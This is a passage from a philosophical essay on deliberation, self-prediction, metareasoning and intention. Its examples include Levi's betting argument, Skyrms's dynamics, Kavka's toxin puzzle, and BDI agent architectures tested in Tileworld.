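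Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are familiar. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, and she has not yet reached a new figure. This describes someone in the middle of a calculation well, but it shows only that a deliberator may lack a settled probability for her options, while Levi's strong thesis is that she should not have one.

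### The argument from betting

Levi and Spohn also argue that the usual way of measuring probabilities fails when a person bets on her own choice. Under that method, if she thinks that 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her probability for rain is 90/200, or 0.45.

Suppose a driver values the bridge 4 units less than the tunnel, and someone offers her a bet that she will take the bridge. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by winning it, which is more than the 4 she loses by taking the worse route. She should buy the bet and take the bridge. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she should decline. Both bets have a price-to-prize ratio of two thirds. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain and not on the ratio, so no ratio can serve as her probability of taking the bridge.

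Rabinowicz, who supplies these figures in reconstructing Spohn's argument, points out that the argument assumes the driver is certain to take the bridge once she has bet on it. That would follow if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she could also be certain that she won't take the worse route, which contradicts even the weak thesis.

In his own version, Levi asks what she would pay for a bet that she will take the tunnel, the option she prefers. Since she can buy the bet and then take the tunnel, she loses nothing by paying any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the tunnel. By the weak thesis, the bridge is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another, so only rationally permitted options would remain, and principles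 of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her own choices. He claims only that she could not use them to calculate expected values and so would have no use for them in deliberating, not that having them would be incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only what she would pay for the bet *together with* taking the tunnel. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Levi replies that taking the tunnel is up to her, so she cannot doubt whether it will accompany the bet. If she considers the bet separately from her choice of route, she has stopped deliberating about the route.

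Levi may well be right about the bets, but a belief can exist even when a bet fails to measure it. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop, so the offer would change the belief it was supposed to measure. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on one's own present choice adds a reward to one of the options. The bet can reveal what a person wants, but not how likely she thinks she is to choose that option.

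Hájek finds a further gap in Levi's argument. A traveller may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which route is rational. Until she works that out, both routes remain serious possibilities for her. Levi could stipulate that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, but such an agent would not need to deliberate. This seems decisive against Levi's argument as an account of deliberation, because people deliberate when they have not yet worked out what their reasons support.

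### Beliefs that a decision makes true

The weak thesis is intuitively appealing even without considering bets, because a person who is already certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that this confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing an illness whatever she does, so the outcome is uncertain but she has nothing to decide about it. In the opposite case, a woman is sure she will end up adopting a child because her best friend, whom she trusts, has told her so. She has not yet decided, because she doesn't yet see her reasons the way her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way without forgetting the prediction, and is more likely to think how well her friend knows her. The adoption still depends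 on her decision, although she is certain what she will decide.

Levi could insist that refusing the child is no longer an option for the woman in Hieronymi's example. But she is still able to refuse, and she still has to work out why she should not. The example therefore counts against the weak thesis, but it preserves the plausible idea that a prediction cannot replace the decision, because evidence that she will adopt the child is not a reason for adopting the child.

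Another way to connect the two is to treat the decision itself as a belief about what one will do. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler start from Anscombe's contrast between predicting and intending. A student may believe that he will fail an exam because he hasn't studied, or because he sees some point in making it true, such as impressing someone he likes. On their view, the second belief is itself an intention to fail. A student who merely predicts that he will pass should change his mind if he learns that the exam is very hard, whereas one who intends to pass can reasonably respond by studying more.

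This view handles Bratman's two bookshops better than Davidson's theory did, since a man can believe that he will stop at one shop without judging it better than the other. It works less well when people doubt that they will succeed. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies, and who seems to intend to make all ten even though he doesn't believe that he will succeed.

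Joyce also allows a deliberator beliefs about her own acts. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the immediate causes of the acts that an agent can create evidence about what she will do by forming them. Suppose a traveller has taken the bridge on nine mornings out of ten. A neighbour should expect her to take it again, but the traveller may set that record aside, because deciding to take the tunnel gives her better evidence. Liu and Price think that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about words, because both sides accept that a deliberator has some state that comes in degrees and concerns what she will do. Joyce calls this state a belief, while opponents in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, who first derived probabilities from betting preferences, would call it an intention.

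### Skyrms's dynamics

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms makes such degrees the main variable in deliberation. The agent begins undecided, with a probability for each of her options, and then repeats four steps:

1. She calculates the expected utility of each option, using her present probabilities.
2. She calculates the value of her present state of indecision, which is the average of those utilities weighted by the probabilities of the options.
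3. She raises the probability of each option that is better than this average, and lowers the others to compensate.
4. She treats her new probabilities as evidence about anything in the world that is correlated with her choice, and starts again.

She stops when the probabilities no longer change. One of the rules Skyrms considers for the third step comes from the mathematician John Nash. If *p* is the present probability of an option, its new probability is

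*p′* = (*k p* + *g*) / (*k* + *G*).

Here *g* is the amount by which the option exceeds the average, or zero if it does not; *G* is the sum of these amounts for all options; and *k* is a positive number that measures how cautiously the agent adjusts.

Suppose the traveller starts with probability 0.5 for each route and *k* is 10. Her state of indecision is worth 6.8, the average of 7.6 for the bridge and 6 for the other route. The bridge exceeds this average by 0.8, so its probability rises to (5 + 0.8)/10.8, or about 0.54. The values of the routes do not depend on which she is likely to take, so the bridge remains the better option and its probability keeps rising towards 1. In this case she could have reached the same result faster by comparing the two values once. The process makes a difference when an agent's own inclination is evidence about the world.

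### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided where to look, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man survives only if they are in different cities.

Let survival be worth 10 and the trip to Aleppo cost 1. Let *p* be the man's present probability of going to Aleppo. Since Death predicts him so well, he also takes *p* to be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. The expected utilities are

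- Aleppo: 10(1 − *p*) − 1
- Damascus: 10*p*.

If the man is strongly inclined to flee, with *p* at 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, so he should lean towards staying. But if *p* then falls to 0.1, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1, so he should lean towards fleeing. The two cities are each worth 4.5 when 9 − 10*p* = 10*p*, which gives *p* = 0.45.

Whether he gets there depends on how fast he adjusts. With *k* at 10, he goes from 0.9 to about 0.50, then 0.47, then 0.46, and settles at 0.45. With *k* at 1, he overshoots, going from 0.9 to 0.10 and then to 0.88, and he keeps swinging between the two cities for as long as he deliberates.

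On Frank Arntzenius's theory, as Hájek reports it, a *mixed decision* just is having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. On this view, a man who finishes deliberating with a probability of 0.45 for going to one city has made a decision. He has reached the state of mind that his reasons support, and there is no further question of which city he ought to prefer. But if choosing means settling on one option, he has not chosen, because he has to sleep somewhere tomorrow night and his probabilities do not determine where.

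Joyce gives a different answer in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). He defends causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it is likely to bring about, but he thinks an agent should act on such ratings only after using all the relevant evidence that is freely available. This evidence includes the man's own inclination. At 0.9 he should not yet act on his preference for Damascus, because taking account of that preference would change it. At 0.45 he has used all his evidence and it favours neither city, so he may go to either. For Joyce, the man is ready to act at the resting point, but he still has to pick a city, as a shopper picks one of twenty identical tins.

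Joyce's answer fits better with the ordinary idea of deciding, but once the man picks Damascus and notices that he has, he should expect Death to be there, and Aleppo looks better again. The value of 4.5 is also doubtful. If Death's predictions of where people finally go are always right, an onlooker who knew this would expect the man to get 0 if he stays and −1 if he flees. Giving an act a probability of 0.45 does not leave it to chance. The man could do that by tossing a fair coin that Death cannot predict, which would make 4.5 realistic. He would then survive half the time and make the trip half the time, for an average of 5 − 0.5.

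On Levi's view, cases of this type are not proper decision problems, because they require the agent to have probabilities for his own acts. Reinterpreting *p* as the strength of an inclination would not help, because the man uses *p* to draw a conclusion about where Death is, and he can do that only if he has some belief about how he is inclined.

### When to stop thinking

Skyrms's agent can recalculate as often as he likes at no cost. A traveller who recalculates over breakfast may miss her appointment. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each piece of thinking as an action with its own expected utility. An agent should think further only while the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the cost of the delay. In its simplest form, the *value of computation* is

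VOC(*c*) = E[ maxₐ *U_c*(*a*) ] − maxₐ *U*(*a*) − cost(*c*).

*U*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action *a*, *U_c*(*a*) is its estimate after computation *c*, and E is the average over the computation's possible results.

Suppose the traveller's 6 for the tunnel is a rough estimate. With a map and the roadworks timetable she could work out a better one, which she thinks is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If it is 4, she will take the bridge, as she would have anyway. If it is 8, she will take the tunnel instead of the bridge, which is worth 7.6, and gain 0.4. The expected improvement is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The calculation is worth doing if the delay lowers her payoff by 0.1, but not if it lowers it by 0.3. If the better estimate could only be 5 or 7, the calculation would be worthless even though she is uncertain of the answer, because neither answer would change her choice.

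The exact value of a computation depends on what the agent might compute afterwards, which is usually too much to work out. Russell and Wefald therefore propose estimating the value of one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately after it. This can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose two independent calculations could each raise or lower the tunnel's value by 1, with equal probability. Neither can change the traveller's choice alone, since one increase brings the tunnel only to 7, which is still less than 7.6. But there is a one in four chance that both raise it, making the tunnel worth 8, so doing both calculations has an expected benefit of 0.1. An agent that considers them one at a time will do neither, even if both take almost no time.

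### The regress of deciding how long to deliberate

Estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation. The traveller spent some time finding that she could gain 0.2 by consulting the map, and she might first have asked whether this estimate was worth the time. Answering that would have taken more time, which raises the same question again. If she had to justify every piece of thinking by earlier thinking, she could never begin.

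The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, or take the first option that is good enough. This avoids the calculation. A traveller who will accept any route worth at least 5 can stop deliberating as soon as she thinks of the tunnel. But the regress returns if she has to work out whether 5 is the right standard.

A better reply is that the agent need not justify each step. Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in its environment. A program can meet this standard by following a simple stopping rule that it never examines. The rule may come from a designer, from evolution or from learning. Somebody may still have to decide how long to look for a good rule, so part of the problem remains. But it is less pressing for a designer,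 who can spend a month on a rule that a program will use a million times, than for a traveller who has one morning.

Psychologists have applied this idea to people under the name *resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They ask which way of thinking would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, then compare the answer with what people do. People don't need to calculate the value of thinking each time, because they can learn it from experience. A commuter can learn over many mornings whether looking at the map is worthwhile, just as she can learn over many trips what the bridge is worth. One can model this as a Markov decision process in which the states are what she has worked out so far, and the actions are to compute further or to stop thinking and act.

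A weakness of this approach is that almost any behaviour looks rational if researchers assume a convenient cost of thinking. They can guard against this by testing whether people change how they think when the best way of thinking changes. Frederick Callaway and colleagues did this in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (2022), using a task that recorded which possible outcomes people inspected as they planned. People adapted their planning to the problem broadly as the optimal model predicted, and no single simple rule described it as well. They also departed from the model systematically, so their rules for when to stop planning were good but not optimal.

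Engineers can also train a program to avoid unnecessary deliberation. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Griffiths rewarded language models for correct answers but subtracted a penalty for unnecessary reasoning text. The models learned to write less with little loss of accuracy. Training had already shaped how much they wrote, so they did not have to calculate whether each sentence was worth writing before they wrote it.

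## Intention as commitment to a plan, in people and in programs

Committing to a plan in advance helps people because they think slowly and often have to act on decisions they made hours earlier. It would not help an agent that could think instantly and without effort. Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around people's limited ability to deliberate. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, usually incomplete ones, that people make ahead of time and then reason from.

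### What an intention does

Suppose the traveller decides on Monday evening to take the tunnel on Tuesday, and would also like a coffee by the river. If her intention lasts until morning and nothing interferes, it will control what she does, but she may want the coffee all day and never have it. Even her strongest desire need not control what she does in this way, because she may not have decided whether to act on it.

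She also tends not to reconsider her intention. She does not compare the routes again when she wakes up, although she might if she heard that the tunnel had flooded. While she holds the intention, she has to work out how to carry it out, including how to pay the toll, and she rules out options that conflict with it, such as a neighbour's offer of a lift over the bridge.

A plan can leave many details open. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes someone who plans to feed a family of four for a weekend. He intends to buy cheese for the pasta, but not a particular amount, and he has not decided whether to put the pasta or the oil in the trolley first. Once he has settled on the meals, he can ignore the music shops he passes on the way.

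According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, planning of this kind lets people decide in advance what to do when they will have no time to think or will think badly. It also lets them undertake long projects whose later stages depend on the earlier ones, and it lets other people rely on them.

### Consistency, means and trying

A plan is of little use if its parts don't fit together. Bratman therefore holds that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. They must also be *means-end coherent*. If she intends an end and believes she must intend a certain means to achieve it, she must intend that means too. If the traveller intends to use the tunnel and believes that the toll booth takes only coins, she must intend to get some coins. Desires don't have to meet these requirements. She can want to spend the whole morning at her appointment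 and also want to spend it by the river.

Bratman defends the requirements on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people whose intentions are consistent, coherent and fairly stable get more of what they rationally want in the long run.

The consistency requirement led Bratman to deny the seemingly obvious claim that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. In his example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims a missile at a target in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this, but he tries for both to improve his chance of hitting one. If he hits the left target, he does so intentionally. If that meant he had intended to hit it, then by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the right one, and his intentions would have been inconsistent with his beliefs. Since his way of playing is sensible, Bratman concludes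 that he intended only to try for each target.

Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies the states that resemble intentions. The man surely fires at the left target with the intention of hitting it, so Bratman has to say that the phrase "with the intention of" is ambiguous. One could instead allow the man to intend both hits, and treat consistency as a demand that good reasons can sometimes outweigh. Spontaneous actions cause a related difficulty, because a person who catches a ball suddenly thrown at her does so intentionally but without a plan. Bratman's theory is strongest on intentions for the future, and weaker on what they have in common with acting intentionally.

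### Whether a decision is a reason

Bratman denies that an intention guides later reasoning by supplying an extra reason, because merely making a bad decision could then turn it into a good one. Suppose the tunnel is worth 6 to the traveller and a ferry is worth 3, but she foolishly decides on the ferry. If her decision counted as a reason worth 4, the ferry would now be worth 7, and she ought to take it. Bratman calls this way of making a decision good *bootstrapping*.

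An extra reason would also be too weak to explain coherence. Suppose the traveller intends to take the ferry and knows that she must buy a ticket. Her dislike of queuing might outweigh the reason her decision supplied, and she would then be right to intend to take the ferry without intending to buy a ticket. But that combination is incoherent however much she dislikes queues. Some philosophers allow intentions to provide reasons only where the action would have been rational anyway. On this view, a man's decision could give him a reason to choose one of two equally good bookshops, but the traveller's decision could not justify taking the ferry.

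The pragmatic argument has its own problem, which also affects the view that people should keep promises because the practice of promising does good. Suppose a habit of sticking to plans benefits the traveller over the years, but today it would lead her to take the ferry. If the benefits of the habit give her a reason to take the ferry today, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, she has good reason to keep a habit that makes her act irrationally, which critics call "rational irrationality".

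In 1987 Bratman accepted something close to the second option. He distinguished between the perspective of someone reasoning within a plan and that of someone assessing it from outside. He later argued that consistency and coherence are also part of governing one's own life, which has value apart from its results. He also adopted John Broome's proposal that the requirements have *wide scope*. On this proposal, it is irrational to intend to take the ferry, believe that this requires intending to buy a ticket, and not intend to buy one, all at once. The traveller can avoid this combination either by intending to buy a ticket or by giving up the ferry, so her foolish decision to take the ferry gives her no reason to buy a ticket.

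This is a good answer to the charge of bootstrapping about means and ends, but it does not explain why a person should care about avoiding the forbidden combination. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think there is no separate requirement to avoid it, only the ordinary reasons for and against each action. The answer also does not explain when the traveller should stick to her intention, since she would be just as coherent if she dropped it every few minutes and formed another.

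### When to reopen a plan

Reconsidering a plan, like any computation, is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose the traveller has a 0.1 chance of finding a route that is better by 4 units, and the effort of rethinking is equivalent to losing 1 unit. Her expected gain is 0.4, so rethinking would leave her worse off by 0.6 on average. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of an improvement were above 0.25.

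But working this out every morning would take some of the thinking she wants to avoid, so she needs a habit. Over a hundred mornings, she would lose 100 and gain about 40 if she always rethought her plan, and lose and gain nothing if she never did. Suppose the radio reports trouble on twenty of those mornings, including eight of the ten on which she could find something better. If she rethinks only when she hears a report, she loses 20 and gains 32.

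On the other two mornings she drives past a better route. Her habit is still the right one, because to catch those two she would have to rethink on eighty quiet mornings, losing 80 to gain 8. Bratman takes a similar view. He observes that people mostly keep or reopen their plans without reflecting on whether to, and he counts this as rational when it results from habits that are reasonable to have. He judges those habits largely by their consequences.

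The charge of rational irrationality is weak in cases like these. The traveller who drives past a better route doesn't know that it is better, so she is not acting against her beliefs. The charge is more serious if she has already noticed the better route, because ignoring it no longer saves her any effort. A defence of sticking to the plan would then need a reason other than saving effort.

### Temptation and the toxin

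Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, gives an example in which that may be so. A man inherits his uncle's wine cellar, and his doctor then tells him that he will die within a year unless he stops drinking. He resolves never to drink again. That evening he reflects that one more bottle would give him great pleasure and make no noticeable difference to his health. This is true, but it will be equally true tomorrow, and if he acts on it every evening he will empty the cellar. He sees his options clearly each time, and he still seems to need his resolution.

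Philosophers distinguish two ways of dealing with such a future. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will prefer at each later stage, rules out any plan he expects to abandon, and takes the best of the rest. If the heir expects to give in, he gives the bottles away, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. A *resolute* chooser, as Edward McClennen calls him, adopts the plan with the best results and follows it because he adopted it, so he can leave the wine in the cellar.

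Gregory Kavka devised a harder test in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account tomorrow morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. She may not arrange anything that would force her to drink it or give her a further incentive to, such as a bet that she will.

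In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman will receive a million dollars if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. The money would be well worth the illness, but by tomorrow afternoon she will either have it or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so if she is rational she expects not to drink. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention, because people's intentions depend on their reasons for acting, not on whether the intention itself would be profitable.

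Suppose that the money is worth 100 to her and the illness is worth −1. A sophisticated chooser works back from tomorrow afternoon, sees that she would not drink, and ends up with 0. A resolute chooser intends to drink, is paid, drinks, and ends up with 99. Commitment had no value of its own in the expected-utility framework, where rewards depended on what the agent did. Here the money is a reward for the intention itself, a kind of benefit that Kavka called an *autonomous effect*.

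David Gauthier sides with the resolute chooser. He holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment if one expects to do better by it than if one had never made it, and 99 is more than 0. Bratman thinks the heir should resist the wine but nobody should drink the toxin. His test is roughly whether a person will later be glad or sorry that she stuck to her plan. If the heir drinks, he can expect to regret the empty cellar. The woman with the million dollars can expect to regret drinking the toxin, because she would have been just as rich without it. Claire Finkelstein proposes assessing the intention and the action together, which favours drinking. She criticises theories that rely on habits of not reconsidering, because such a habit may produce the action without making it rational.

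Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses a milder case that Howard Sobel invented. Someone offers you a nickel now if you intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and you may keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Mintoff thinks that a rational person could surely form this intention, and that handing over the pencil must then have become rational, since rational people don't intend to do irrational things. He makes the same claim about a man who accepts thirty dollars in advance for mowing a lawn.

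Sobel suggested that a person might make a decision irrevocable by sheer willpower. It would be like handcuffing herself to the stove to avoid answering the door, but "all in her head". Mintoff replies that the result would not be an intention, because a woman in handcuffs may struggle against them, cannot free herself if she realises she has made a mistake, and does not reason from them to further steps. Resolute choice must therefore be revocable, so it is hard to see what keeps the woman to her plan once the money is in her account.

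Kavka's conclusion seems right about the toxin, where the only reason the resolute chooser can give for drinking is that she had planned to. Losing the money does not prove that the sophisticated chooser reasons badly, because the billionaire is paying people to expect to act without a good reason. But in the lawn case, the owner relied on the man's word, so the man has a reason to mow that does not depend on his intention. Most real commitments that bring rewards in advance are like the lawn case.

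### Intention in logic

Bratman's theory had an unusually direct influence on computer science. With David Israel and Martha Pollack, he used it to design an artificial agent guided by beliefs, desires and intentions. The design was later named IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Cariani remarks that the designer of such an agent can avoid the old dispute about whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Either way, a program can store its intentions separately because they have a different function.

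Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal definition in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They begin with the possible futures that the agent has chosen from among those it believes possible, and they call whatever is true in all of the chosen futures a goal. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if

- it believes that *p* is not true now,
- it has the goal that *p* will be true later, and
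- it will not drop this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it and of having believed, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out accidents. A driver who meant to use the tunnel, but entered it believing she was on the road to the bridge, has not done what she intended.

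The definition also distinguishes intended results from foreseen side effects. If the traveller is sure that she will delay the driver behind her, the delay occurs in every future she has chosen, so it is one of her goals in this technical sense. But if she learns that traffic is light and she may not delay him after all, she can drop the goal even though a delay is still possible, so the goal was not persistent. The rival who wants to delay that driver will keep his goal and look for another way to achieve it. Anscombe's test would distinguish the traveller from the rival in the same way.

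An agent with a persistent goal is fanatical, since it won't drop the goal just because the goal is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing that some further condition holds. For example, an agent that wants to cross a river may drop that goal if it no longer believes it has an appointment on the other side.

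Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff took intention as basic instead of defining it by goals and persistence. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, they represent each possible world as a tree whose branches are the different ways the future might go. One set of worlds represents what the agent believes, another what it wants, and another what it intends. They can then state how committed the agent is. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent gives up when success is no longer among its goals. In their notation, single-minded commitment to bringing about φ is

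INTEND(AF φ) → A[ INTEND(AF φ) U (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL EF φ) ].

AF φ means that φ eventually comes true on every future branch, EF φ means that it does so on at least one, and U means "until". The formula therefore means that an agent that intends φ to come about will, on every branch, keep intending this until it believes φ is true or no longer believes that φ can come about.

### The loop

These definitions specify how an agent's attitudes should be related, but not how a program should compute them. Most BDI programs run some version of this loop:

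```
B = initial beliefs
I = initial intentions
repeat:
    observe the world and revise B
    D = options(B, I)
    I = filter(B, D, I)
    plan = make_plan(B, I)
    while plan has steps left
          and I is neither achieved nor impossible:
        carry out the next step of plan
        observe the world and revise B
        if reconsider(B, I):
            D = options(B, I)
            I = filter(B, D, I)
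        if plan no longer suits B and I:
            plan = make_plan(B, I)
```

Suppose such a program drives the traveller's car. It observes the traffic and generates options that its present intentions allow. `filter` then chooses which of these options to pursue. `make_plan` works out the turns, and the inner loop carries them out one at a time. The conditions for leaving the inner loop are those of a single-minded agent.

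The line with `reconsider` determines how much the intention matters. If the test always succeeds, the program chooses again after every step. If it always fails, the program considers new options only when it has finished or can't go on. The test must also take less computation than the two lines it controls, since otherwise the program might as well run them every time.

### Bold and cautious agents

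To find out how often a program should reconsider its plan, researchers needed a world they could speed up and slow down. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented one in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to score points, while holes appear and disappear at random.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scores by walking to a hole. The agent sees the whole grid and plans a route to only one hole at a time. They varied how many steps the world takes for each step of the agent, and how long planning takes. A *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step, a *bold* one finished its current plan before reconsidering, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's score as a fraction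 of the points it could have won.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 12 units, while a cautious agent that plans before every step needs 30. If holes last for hundreds of units, the bold agent can fill two and a half times as many. If they last for about eight, the bold agent keeps arriving after the hole has disappeared, while the cautious one can turn towards a closer hole.

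The experiment supports Bratman's view that habits of reconsideration should be judged by their results, and implies that no single degree of stability is right for every agent. It is less informative about people, who don't usually reconsider at fixed intervals. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that responded to events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. Cariani expects such rules to do better than a timer, because reconsideration should depend on how the world and the agent have changed, not on how much time has passed. He also dislikes the word "bold" for agents that never change their plans, and calls them stubborn.

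### What should trigger reconsideration

In IRMA, the agent ignores options that conflict with its plans unless a *filter override* lets one through. The agent then deliberates about that option and may still keep its original plan. Cariani points out that the override must be imperfect, because if it always let through exactly the options that deliberation would choose, deliberation would be unnecessary.

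Pollack and Ringuette's override lets the agent consider a new hole only if it is worth more points than the present target by some margin. The agent can deliberate more carefully by dividing a hole's score by the estimated work, which is the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. Suppose the agent is heading for a 10-point hole four steps away that needs one tile, which is three steps from the hole. Its estimated value is 10/(4 + 6), or 1. A 6-point hole then opens two steps away and needs one tile, which is right next to it, so its value is 6/(2 + 2), or 1.5. The agent would choose the new hole if it deliberated, but an override that requires more points would prevent it from considering that hole.

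One could compare overall desirability instead of points, but calculating how desirable each option is may take most of the effort of deliberating. Martijn Schut and colleagues proposed a test that needs less computation, which they regard as a form of reasoning about reasoning. Their agent divides its average distance from all squares by the number of new holes, and keeps its plan if the distance to its target is smaller than the result. With a target four steps away and an average distance of ten, it keeps its plan after two new holes have appeared, because four is less than 10/2, but reconsiders after five, because four is more than 10/5. Cariani objects that the test ignores what the holes are worth and where they are, and that the agent is only checking some features of its surroundings, not reasoning about its reasoning.

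He proposes that the agent monitor the separate factors that make an option desirable, provided that it already knows them or can estimate them at almost no cost. He calls these *known determinants*. If *dᵢ* is one of them, a new option triggers reconsideration when, for at least one *i*,

*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*,

where *τᵢ* is a threshold for that factor. The 6-point hole would now get through, because it is two steps closer, as long as the threshold for closeness is less than two steps. The agent compares an option only with an intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. News of a concert in another town might reopen a plan to see a musical, but not a plan about what to cook.

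Cariani's rule takes little computation and applies to any task, but it has predictable faults. A worthless hole right beside the agent would trigger deliberation, while a hole that is slightly better in every respect might never do so, even if the small advantages add up to a large one. The rule's performance therefore depends heavily on the thresholds, which it does not determine. Cariani wants simulations that compare the rule with its alternatives.

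### Plans and policies

If a BDI program only approximates the policy of an ideal agent, its intentions might be no more than a way of saving computation. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, show how large that saving can be. In the simpler Tileworld, a state is the agent's position and the set of squares that contain holes, so an *n* by *n* grid has *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A three-by-three grid has 4,608, a five-by-five grid has 838,860,800, and a seven-by-seven grid has more than 10¹⁶. They estimate that an ordinary computer could solve the Markov decision process exactly only for grids up to four or five squares wide.

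They therefore tested a BDI program against simplified decision processes. One considered only the nearest holes, and another combined the solutions for four overlapping four-by-four grids. The simplified processes did better on a seven-by-seven grid, but the BDI program did better on a twenty-by-twenty one. Its intentions were thus useful when the decision process was too large to approximate well.

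Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, translate between MDP agents, which follow a policy, and BDI agents, which commit to a plan. To get a plan from a policy, they follow the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until they reach a state that is better than its neighbours. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan. They prove that the BDI agent's plans will match the optimal policy if every action has only one possible outcome, the BDI agent always picks the intention and plan with the highest reward, and both agents break ties in the same way.

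They extend the result to uncertain outcomes by assuming that the program chooses intentions and plans that maximise expected utility. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because to match the best policy, the program must value each plan together with the changes it would later make to it. The traveller's best policy was to set off for the bridge and divert if there was a jam, which was worth 7.6. The bridge was more likely to be clear than jammed, so the plan taken from this policy is to set off for the bridge and drive across. Without the diversion, that plan is worth only 6. If the probability of a clear bridge were 0.55, it would be worth 5.5, and a program that compared fixed plans would choose the tunnel, although the best policy would still begin with the bridge.

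The traveller can recover the difference by reconsidering her plan. If she follows the extracted plan but rethinks when she sees a jam, she can expect the full 7.6, minus a deduction for the effort of rethinking. She doesn't have to work out at home what she would do in a jam, which saves almost no work with one junction but could save most of it in a city.

In the other direction, Simari and Parsons turn a plan into a policy by giving the states along its path steadily rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3. They then apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to fill in values for the remaining states. Stopping the calculation early still gives a usable policy, since an agent that strays will head back to the path. But the policy reproduces the program's behaviour only while the program keeps the same intentions. Covering every intention the program might adopt would require running its deliberation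 in every state, which Simari and Parsons concede would take at least as much computation as solving the decision process directly.

Even that would not reproduce a bold agent. Suppose two identical bold agents stand on the same square of the same grid. One set out for a hole in the north before a better hole opened in the south, and the other started planning after it opened. They will walk in opposite directions, so no policy that depends only on the grid and the agent's position can describe both. One policy can describe both if the state includes each agent's current intention, but then the intention helps explain the action.

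Intention is therefore a shortcut in the sense that an agent with unlimited computing power could do equally well without it, except where others reward the intention itself, as the billionaire does. In an agent with limited computing power, intention is a real part of the mechanism and affects the agent's behaviour. An observer could detect it by opening a slightly better hole behind each of several agents and seeing which ones turn round.

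## Experiments on when people decide

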